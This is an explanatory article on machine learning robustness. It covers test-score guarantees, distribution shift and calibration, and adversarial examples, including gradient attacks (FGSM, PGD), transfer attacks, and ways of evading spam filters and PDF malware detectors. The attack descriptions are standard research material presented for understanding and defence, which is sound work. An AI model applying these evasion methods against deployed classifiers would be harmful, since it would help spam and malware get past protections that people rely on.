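# Why machine learning outputs change under small input disturbances and new conditions

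## What does a test score guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Robustness is a trained machine learning model's ability to keep predicting well when its inputs change. A machine learning model is a program that gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples instead of from a programmer, and the examples never cover everything the model will encounter in use. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, make the definition testable by calling a model robust if changes within a stated range do not push its performance below a stated tolerance. The range and tolerance matter because every model fails under some change.

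Inputs change for different reasons. An adversary may alter one on purpose to make the model err, which makes it an adversarial example. Noise, blur or snow on a road sign may disturb an input without anyone intending it, which researchers call a corruption. Or the whole population of inputs may change, as when a hospital's patients grow older or a company takes its product to another country. An ordinary test score doesn't measure how a model handles any of these changes, but it does provide a fairly strong guarantee.

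### Scores, thresholds and test sets

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class, such as spam or not spam. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, starts with a very simple example. A lecturer wants to predict whether a student will pass the final exam from the student's average homework grade, out of 100. The lecturer uses last year's grades and exam results as training data. The resulting classifier predicts a pass if the average is above a threshold, such as 60.

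A spam filter gives each email a numerical score and files the email as spam if the score exceeds a decision threshold. Large neural networks end in a similar step. When there are many classes, the class with the highest score is usually chosen, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

Error on the training data is a poor guide to how a model will perform on new inputs, because the model can memorise that data. A rule that copies the label of the most similar training example, for instance, makes no mistakes on the training set. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, the test data. The fraction of these that the model gets wrong is the measured error. The true error is the fraction it would get wrong over the entire population of inputs, and nobody can observe it directly.

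Applying a test score to later use relies on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from one unchanging source. The inputs the model receives in use must also come from that source.

### Hoeffding's bound

Write 1 for each test example that the classifier gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right. The measured error is the average of these n numbers, so estimating the true error is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Wassily Hoeffding published the standard answer in 1963. For any gap t,

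P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test examples, t is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136, so the measured error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. If a classifier gets 5% of such a test set wrong, its true error is between 3.6% and 6.4%, unless the test set is one of the 5% of samples for which the gap is larger.

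The bound is somewhat loose because it holds for any classifier and any source. Using the usual normal approximation, *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates that 10,000 examples are enough to measure the error to within one percentage point, while the two-sided Hoeffding bound requires about 18,400. In both cases, the gap shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

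The guarantee assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. If a developer tests several classifiers and keeps the best, the winner may simply have been lucky. Seldin shows that comparing M candidates adds ln M under the square root, which widens the margin only slightly. With 20 candidates, the 1.4-point margin grows to 1.8. This simple correction covers only candidates that existed before anyone opened the test set, so it no longer applies once a developer uses the first model's score to design the second.

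Hoeffding's proof uses independence to split the expected value of an exponential of the summed errors into a product of n factors, which gives a bound that falls exponentially as n grows. Without independence, this split fails. Seldin sets an exercise on how far the average can then stay from the mean, and one solution is to toss a fair coin once and copy the result n times. Each entry has a mean of one half, but the average is always 0 or 1, however large n is. Real test sets are rarely this dependent, but many images from one patient or one stretch of road carry less information than the same number of separate cases.

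The guarantee assumes an unchanged source because the "true error" in the formula is the error over whatever source supplied the test set. In Seldin's example, a language model is trained and tested on *The Wall Street Journal*, then applied to Twitter. The bound remains correct for the newspaper but doesn't cover Twitter. Collecting more newspaper articles would only narrow the interval around the model's error on the newspaper. Using a model can also change the source. If a network operator reroutes traffic because a model predicts congestion on a link, the congestion no longer follows the old pattern.

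The bound also does not cover any particular input. Under the homework rule, a student with 60.5 is predicted to pass, but lowering the mark by one changes the prediction to "fail". The test score records only whether each prediction was right, so it would be the same whether most students were within one mark of the threshold or twenty marks from it. A model with 1% true error could fail on every input it now gets right if each were changed imperceptibly in a particular way. More i.i.d. test examples would not reveal this, because inputs changed in that way rarely occur by chance. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe success on i.i.d. data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

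### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability that input x occurs with label y in training, and q(x, y) the same probability when the model is in use. Any difference between p and q is a distribution shift. The joint probability factors as either p(x)·p(y|x) or p(y)·p(x|y), where the bar means "given". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies the standard kinds of shift according to which factor changes.

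In covariate shift, the data distribution changes from p(x)·p(y|x) to q(x)·p(y|x). How often each input appears changes, but the probability of each label given the input does not. An example is a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where cats are still labeled as cats.

In label shift, p(y)·p(x|y) becomes q(y)·p(x|y), so the classes change in frequency but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During a flu epidemic, more people have flu, but flu still causes the same cough and fever.

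In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) becomes q(y|x), so the right answer for the same input changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the correct word for the same drink depends on the region.

A real change may violate all of these assumptions, but some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose everyone starts calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats" tomorrow. A previously perfect classifier would then be wrong every time, but the images would be unchanged, so no one could detect the failure from unlabelled inputs alone.

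Concept shift also compares p(y|x) with q(y|x) at the same x, which is impossible if the inputs in use never occurred in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The transport plan pairs training inputs with field inputs, and the measure of concept shift compares labels across the pairs. An added entropy term makes the plan unique, so the measure has a single value even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term label shift more loosely. It gives the same formula but illustrates it with the arrival of an entirely new class, which is a harder problem than a change in the proportions of existing classes.

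### The same model, with fewer sick people

Label shift can make a system useless even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose we apply a screening model to 10,000 people at two levels of prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. The model has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of sick people) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of healthy people).

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
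| Sick people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Half the alarms were right before, and now about one in twelve is. The last row is the uncomfortable one. Accuracy has not moved, so anyone who watches accuracy alone will see nothing wrong. (At 1% prevalence, a model that never raised an alarm would score 99%.)

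The general formula, with π for prevalence, is

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity·π / [sensitivity·π + (1 − specificity)·(1 − π)]

*AETHER*, a paper on a smartphone video system that monitors transplanted tissue for failing blood supply, shows how the share of correct alarms falls when the complication is rarer. In the study group, 24% of cases had the complication and 71% of alarms were correct. At a more realistic prevalence of 5%, with the same sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 89%, the paper projects that about 29% of alarms would be correct.

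Such projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, which is the label shift assumption in medical terms. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable, but acknowledges that in practice they can vary with prevalence. They can also vary between data sets. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* describes a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. On one collection of recordings it caught 58.3% of cases with a specificity of 99.3%, and on another it caught 99.2% with a specificity of 89.7%. If 2% of a screened population had the condition, the formula gives 63% correct alarms at the first pair of values and about 16% at the second. When a condition is rare, most people screened don't have it, so even a modest drop in specificity can add many false alarms.

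### Calibration and AUROC

A developer can trade sensitivity against specificity by moving the threshold, so each pair of values describes the model at only one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to be ill.

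A model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but makes the probabilities wrong. Label shift has a similar effect. AUROC compares a random sick person with a random healthy one, so it doesn't depend on prevalence, but calibration does. If the screening model learned at 10% prevalence to assign a probability of 50% to its alarms, it will still assign 50% at 1% prevalence, where the correct figure is 8%. A high AUROC in one population therefore doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be correct in another.

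### Average error and worst-case error

All of the measures so far are averages over a population. For a new population q, the average error is

E over (x, y) from q of 1[f(x) ≠ y]

where f is the classifier and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Worst-case error keeps the old population and gives an opponent some room around each input:

E over (x, y) from p of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y]

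Here δ is a perturbation, a change to a single input that should not change the correct answer, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) explains that an input counts as an error if any permitted perturbation causes a misclassification. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. An attack searches for a perturbation that causes an error and may miss one that exists, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the worst-case accuracy on the test set, but never lower.

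A model's error under random perturbations can be far lower than its worst-case error. Suppose a model classifies every test image correctly, but one in a thousand of the permitted perturbations around each image changes the output. Its error is then 0.1% under random perturbations and 100% in the worst case. Real models show a somewhat similar gap. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that classifiers vulnerable to worst-case perturbations are fairly robust to random noise.

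The relevant figure depends on who or what picks the perturbation. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* argues that worst-case training overcompensates for a few rare events, and proposes tolerating errors on a small fraction of perturbations. That seems sensible for rain and sensor noise, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker, who deliberately looks for those rare events.

A budget also needs a measure of size, and two are common. One, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) describes it as a standard choice in work on classification. The other, written ℓ2, is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

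The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures of size can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Take a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.1 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white has a size of 1 by both measures. Changing every pixel is therefore the smaller perturbation under ℓ∞, by a factor of ten, but the larger under ℓ2, by a factor of 2.8. A robust accuracy figure means little without both the measure and the size limit ε.

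Neither measure shows whether the meaning of an image has changed. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel leaves it the same digit to a reader, but pixels along the edge of a stroke can change from black to white, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change. A size limit small enough to keep perturbations invisible also excludes fog, snow and most other conditions a camera is exposed to outdoors.

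## How can a change too small to see flip a model's output?

A classifier's score depends on thousands of input values, and an attacker can change all of them. If each change is tiny but pushes the score the same way, the pushes add up. Random noise of the same size pushes the score up in some places and down in others, so its effects mostly cancel. Spammers exploited this difference years before anyone studied it in images.

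### From spam filters to images

Spam filters of the early 2000s scored a message by adding up a weight for each word, positive for words common in spam and negative for words common in ordinary mail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out how to beat such a filter with the fewest added words, by adding those with the most negative weights first. Their filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in a test collection, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message.

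That spammer knew the filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek attacked filters trained on Hotmail messages without assuming this knowledge. By sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked, an attacker could find 30 words that, when added, got half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made a message look slightly more like spam.

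Many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool, because they have no simple list of weights to exploit. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. When its designers tested it, they got only 0.025% of their malicious files past it. But they used an attack suited to linear models, so the test gave little evidence of how well the detector would resist a better attack.

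In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced a better attack that uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. The gradient guides an attack on a nonlinear model as the list of weights does for a linear one. They tested the attack on PDF malware detectors that count keywords, and only added keywords because deleting content can break the file. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. A nonlinear detector of the same family took somewhat more additions to evade, but it failed too.

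Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in images while trying to understand what networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to have to alter the object or its background visibly to change a network's answer. The changes needed were almost invisible. The team coined the term "adversarial examples" and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one demonstration, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches.

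### Adding up 10,000 small changes

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the model predicts "yes" when the score is above 0, and an attacker who wants a "no" may change each input by at most ε. The attacker's best move is to lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the total is

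largest possible change in score = ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this derivation to argue that even a simple model can be fragile. For example, a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that lowers the score, each one lowers it by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1.0. A score of 0.5, a "yes", becomes −0.5, a "no". An ε of 0.005 would have been enough to bring the score to the threshold of 0.

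If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the 10,000 contributions still have size 0.0001 each, but their signs are random. The typical total (the standard deviation) is then √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The aimed change is therefore 100 times as effective as the random one. For n pixels with weights of equal size, the ratio is √n. The two perturbations have the same size under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and differ only in direction.

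The coin tosses could flip the score of 0.5 by luck only if their total landed 50 standard deviations from its average. Hoeffding's bound puts the probability of this below exp(−1250), or less than one in 10⁵⁴².

Experiments on handwritten digits show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues took a small network that classified all its training digits correctly. Aimed changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every one. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. In another test, noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. An aimed change of 0.25 per pixel raised its error to 99%. That change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

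### Following the gradient

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no fixed list of weights exists. Close to any particular image, though, the network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The attacker usually works with the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

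altered image = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, which standard training software already performs. They tried it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε at 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, the network misclassified 87% of the altered images. It gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so its high confidence did not mean an answer was correct.

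Increasing the budget of a one-step attack may barely raise the error rate. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of around 63–69% for one-step attacks with budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. The rate probably changes so little because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide further away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) offers some support for this explanation, reporting that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. This finding also counts against a purely linear account of why adversarial examples exist.

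The remedy is to take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack:

next image = Π[current image + α·sign(gradient at the current image)]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 grey levels and a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes to other pixels have by then reversed the sign of the gradient at this pixel, the next step lowers it to 106. The one-step attack would have left the pixel at 108.

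PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart it many times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients wouldn't do much better. It is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse point that gradients don't lead to. (PGD was also less new than it looked. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors already took repeated gradient steps and projected the result back into the allowed region.)

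An undefended image model classifies almost no images correctly under attacks of this kind. A single gradient-sign step cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 13%. Szegedy and colleagues also searched in repeated steps, but they let the size of the change vary between images. Their attack cut the accuracy of their digit classifiers to 0%.

### What the attacker has to know

Calculating the gradient directly requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows what kind of model it is and what inputs it uses, but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows quite a lot. For example, anyone attacking an image classifier that names animals knows that the inputs are pixels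 and that the training data were pictures of animals.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can train a substitute model and attack that first. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on, and let the attacker label them with that detector. The attacker trained a copy on those labels, used the copy's gradient to create attack files, and sent those files to the real detector. This worked only slightly less often than an attack with full knowledge of the detector.

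The substitute attack depends on transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two disjoint halves and trained a network on each. They made the smallest changes that fooled the first network on every test digit. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these changed digits, against 2.4% with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% with noise of that size.

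Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. In the linear example, partial similarity can be enough. Suppose the substitute's weights agree in sign with the target's for only 80% of the 10,000 inputs. Then 80% of the changes push the target's score the way the attacker wants and the other 20% push it back, so the score moves by 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, enough to flip a score of 0.5. With only 55% agreement, the score moves by 0.1, which is too little to flip it but still ten times the typical effect of random signs.

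To test this explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues ran a simple linear classifier on examples made to fool a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A strongly nonlinear model agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. They concluded that shared linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

An attacker who relies on transfer may not want the smallest successful change, because a change that barely fools the substitute may well fail on the target. Biggio and Roli call the focus on minimal changes a misconception. They recommend measuring how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows, with the attacker making the largest allowed change each time.

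### Weak attacks and overrated defences

A weak attack makes a model look strong, as had already happened in the PDF experiments. Neural networks seemed much more robust than the other detectors only because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the attack evaded the networks much more often.

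Several later defences had the same effect. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. The adversarial examples still existed, and new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

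Some defences put a step with no usable gradient in front of the network, such as rounding every pixel. Rounding makes the output change in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a rounded image is nearly identical to the original, so the attacker can run the model with the rounding in place and ignore it when calculating the gradient. That gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defences change each image at random before classifying it, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A few pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes far too large. Athalye and colleagues avoided the chain by rewriting the problem in terms of a different variable.

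Four of the seven defences, tested on their own, ended with 0% accuracy. Two of these were for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, with a budget of about 8 grey levels. An undefended photograph classifier would probably score about the same, because once an attacker gets around such a defence, what remains is roughly an ordinary network. The best CIFAR-10 result, 47% at the same budget, came from Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images and doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

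Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is only blocking the search for adversarial examples. One is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, and another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the image altogether, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. Researchers began treating the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs.

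*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package meant to keep defenders from choosing the attacks used to test their own models. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, a third looks for the nearest point where the model's answer changes, and the fourth uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four fools the model. Combining attacks helps even when they seem equally strong, because they can succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of images, but have only half of those images in common, together they fool it on 60%.

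Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026), but its fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses. Talluri describes a later attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. He also cites work by Kassis and colleagues (2025) on defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classification. Earlier tests had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outputs. When both mistakes were corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed.

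## Why are trained models so sensitive to small changes?

The linear argument explains how thousands of tiny input changes add up once a model's weights are fixed, but not why training keeps producing models that are so sensitive to them. Researchers have offered many explanations and agree on none. Proposed causes include the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, which would affect any model that makes errors; patterns in the training data that people cannot see; and the way networks compress information into their layers.

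### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Every input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points from spheres in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. They then ran a gradient attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

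Trained models are sensitive to small changes because of how area is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point's coordinate along any axis has a typical size of 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Nearly all the area therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever axis defines the poles.

Suppose a model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are furthest from everything else if they all sit in a cap around one pole. But there is so little area near the pole that a cap holding 1% of the sphere must reach down to a height of about 0.10, close to the band that holds nearly all the other points. Any other arrangement brings the errors closer still. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem puts the limit at roughly

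average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 / 22.4 = 0.104. Making errors ten times rarer raises the limit only to 3.09 / 22.4 = 0.138. The limit holds for every model, and the 60 networks of three designs that Gilmer and colleagues trained all came close to it.

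The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, and on this task a model can avoid them entirely. A rule that classifies points by whether their distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 is always right. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest amount of data to learn a classifier for the spheres that is near-perfect even under attack. One of Gilmer and colleagues' designs, which suited spheres especially well, also learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data. With a million training examples, the same design still made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. In high dimensions, boundary errors in different directions can cancel for almost every random point, but an attacker can search for the points where they don't.

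*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The argument still requires each class to take up enough of the space, and classes of real images may not. For the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from them on average. The nearest errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a model to be about five times as robust at a similar error rate.

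Robustness can also improve while the error rate on ordinary images rises. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to 8 grey levels, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. Errors on ordinary images therefore cannot explain why the ordinarily trained network was so much less robust.

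Human vision is a further difficulty for the geometric account. People also see high-dimensional images and sometimes misjudge them, but the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. (The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system.)

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also explain the sensitivity geometrically, but attribute it to the network. They argue that a network classifies far too many inputs as, say, a cat. To sample these inputs, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. With an ordinary network, the results still looked like noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the samples varied in effectively 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs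 of one class. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog has a "cat" input close by.

Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, but for a few classes their samples were recognisable as horses or dogs. This fits the theory, though the comparison with people is uneven. It compares every input that a network assigns to a class with only the photographs that exist, and a person would also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions. The high dimension counts may also be partly a result of fragility, because if a short step from random noise is enough to reach "cat", the samples will keep most of the noise's variation.

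### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models are fragile because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

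so that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make it as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it. Training rewards accuracy alone, so the model picks up both kinds. (A shortcut is different, because it can fail in new conditions without any attacker.)

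The main evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is an experiment with seemingly wrong labels. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 training photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then saved it with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, which to a person would have looked like normal photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

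When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The network could hardly have learned this from the visible content, because dogs, for example, appeared under every label about equally often.

A second, stricter version gave every dog the same wrong label, say "horse", and gave every other class its own fixed replacement. A network that learned from the visible content would label the test dogs as horses and score close to zero. The network trained on these labels scored 43.7%, so the faint perturbations must have contained information that also holds for ordinary photographs.

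The theory also explains why attacks often transfer from one network to another, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

### Objections to the non-robust-feature account

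Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might add traces of robust features, which would help the new network when the labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this explains a small part of the accuracy. Such traces don't explain the result with fixed labels, where robust features point to the wrong class.

Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious problem by creating adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. Crawford and colleagues repeated both the original experiment and Nakkiran's. Their version of the original gave accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels. When they used perturbations designed not to affect other networks, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. A new network learned nothing from these perturbations, even though they fooled the network they were made for.

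Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs. To estimate how common these bugs are, they trained four copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output. They compared this change with the usual difference in output between two ordinary images of the classes involved. When attacks were limited to 1 grey level, 51% of the successful ones changed the copies' output by less than a twentieth of that difference. At 8 grey levels, only 0.1% did. Very small attacks therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit something the copies share.

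It is harder to say whether the shared weakness is a feature of the data. The method counts anything that affects all the copies as a feature, including any flaw that their shared design and training procedure produce every time.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network responds to, and ordinary training on it produced a partly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a model had 42.2% accuracy under disturbances of 3 grey levels but only 2.0% under disturbances of 8. An adversarially trained model had 61.6% accuracy at 8 grey levels.

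*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. According to Crawford and colleagues, it also took the limited robustness of a model trained on images filtered to keep robust features as a sign that such features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead suggest that the model built new non-robust features out of the filtered images. If they are right, the fragility comes partly from how networks learn, and cleaning the data won't fully remove it.

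### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so features whose directions overlap rarely interfere with each other. It is also common; for example, ResNet-18, a widely used image network, sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes using a final layer of 512 numbers.

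The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length 1 from one point, 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two, measured by their dot product, is −½. The layer multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature (a₁, a₂ or a₃) and stores only the sum. To read feature 1 back, the network measures how far the sum extends along the first arrow:

reading 1 = a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

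If feature 1 has strength 1 and the others are absent, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. The network can set negative readings to zero, so it recovers the input perfectly. But raising feature 2 lowers reading 1, even though feature 1 hasn't changed.

Suppose the network reports feature 1 as present when its reading is above 0.5, and an attacker can change each strength by up to δ. The best attack lowers feature 1 and raises the other two:

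reading 1 = (1 − δ) − ½δ − ½δ = 1 − 2δ

The reading falls to 0.5 at δ = 0.25, even though feature 1 still has a strength of 0.75. In three dimensions, the arrows could be at right angles. The reading would then be 1 − δ, and the attacker would need to double δ to 0.5 to lower the reading by the same amount.

The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 features share 20 dimensions, and each of the other 99 overlaps with the target feature by 0.2 or −0.2, then a change of size δ in every feature can move the target's reading by δ × (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 21δ. The changes add up as in the linear argument, with overlaps in place of weights.

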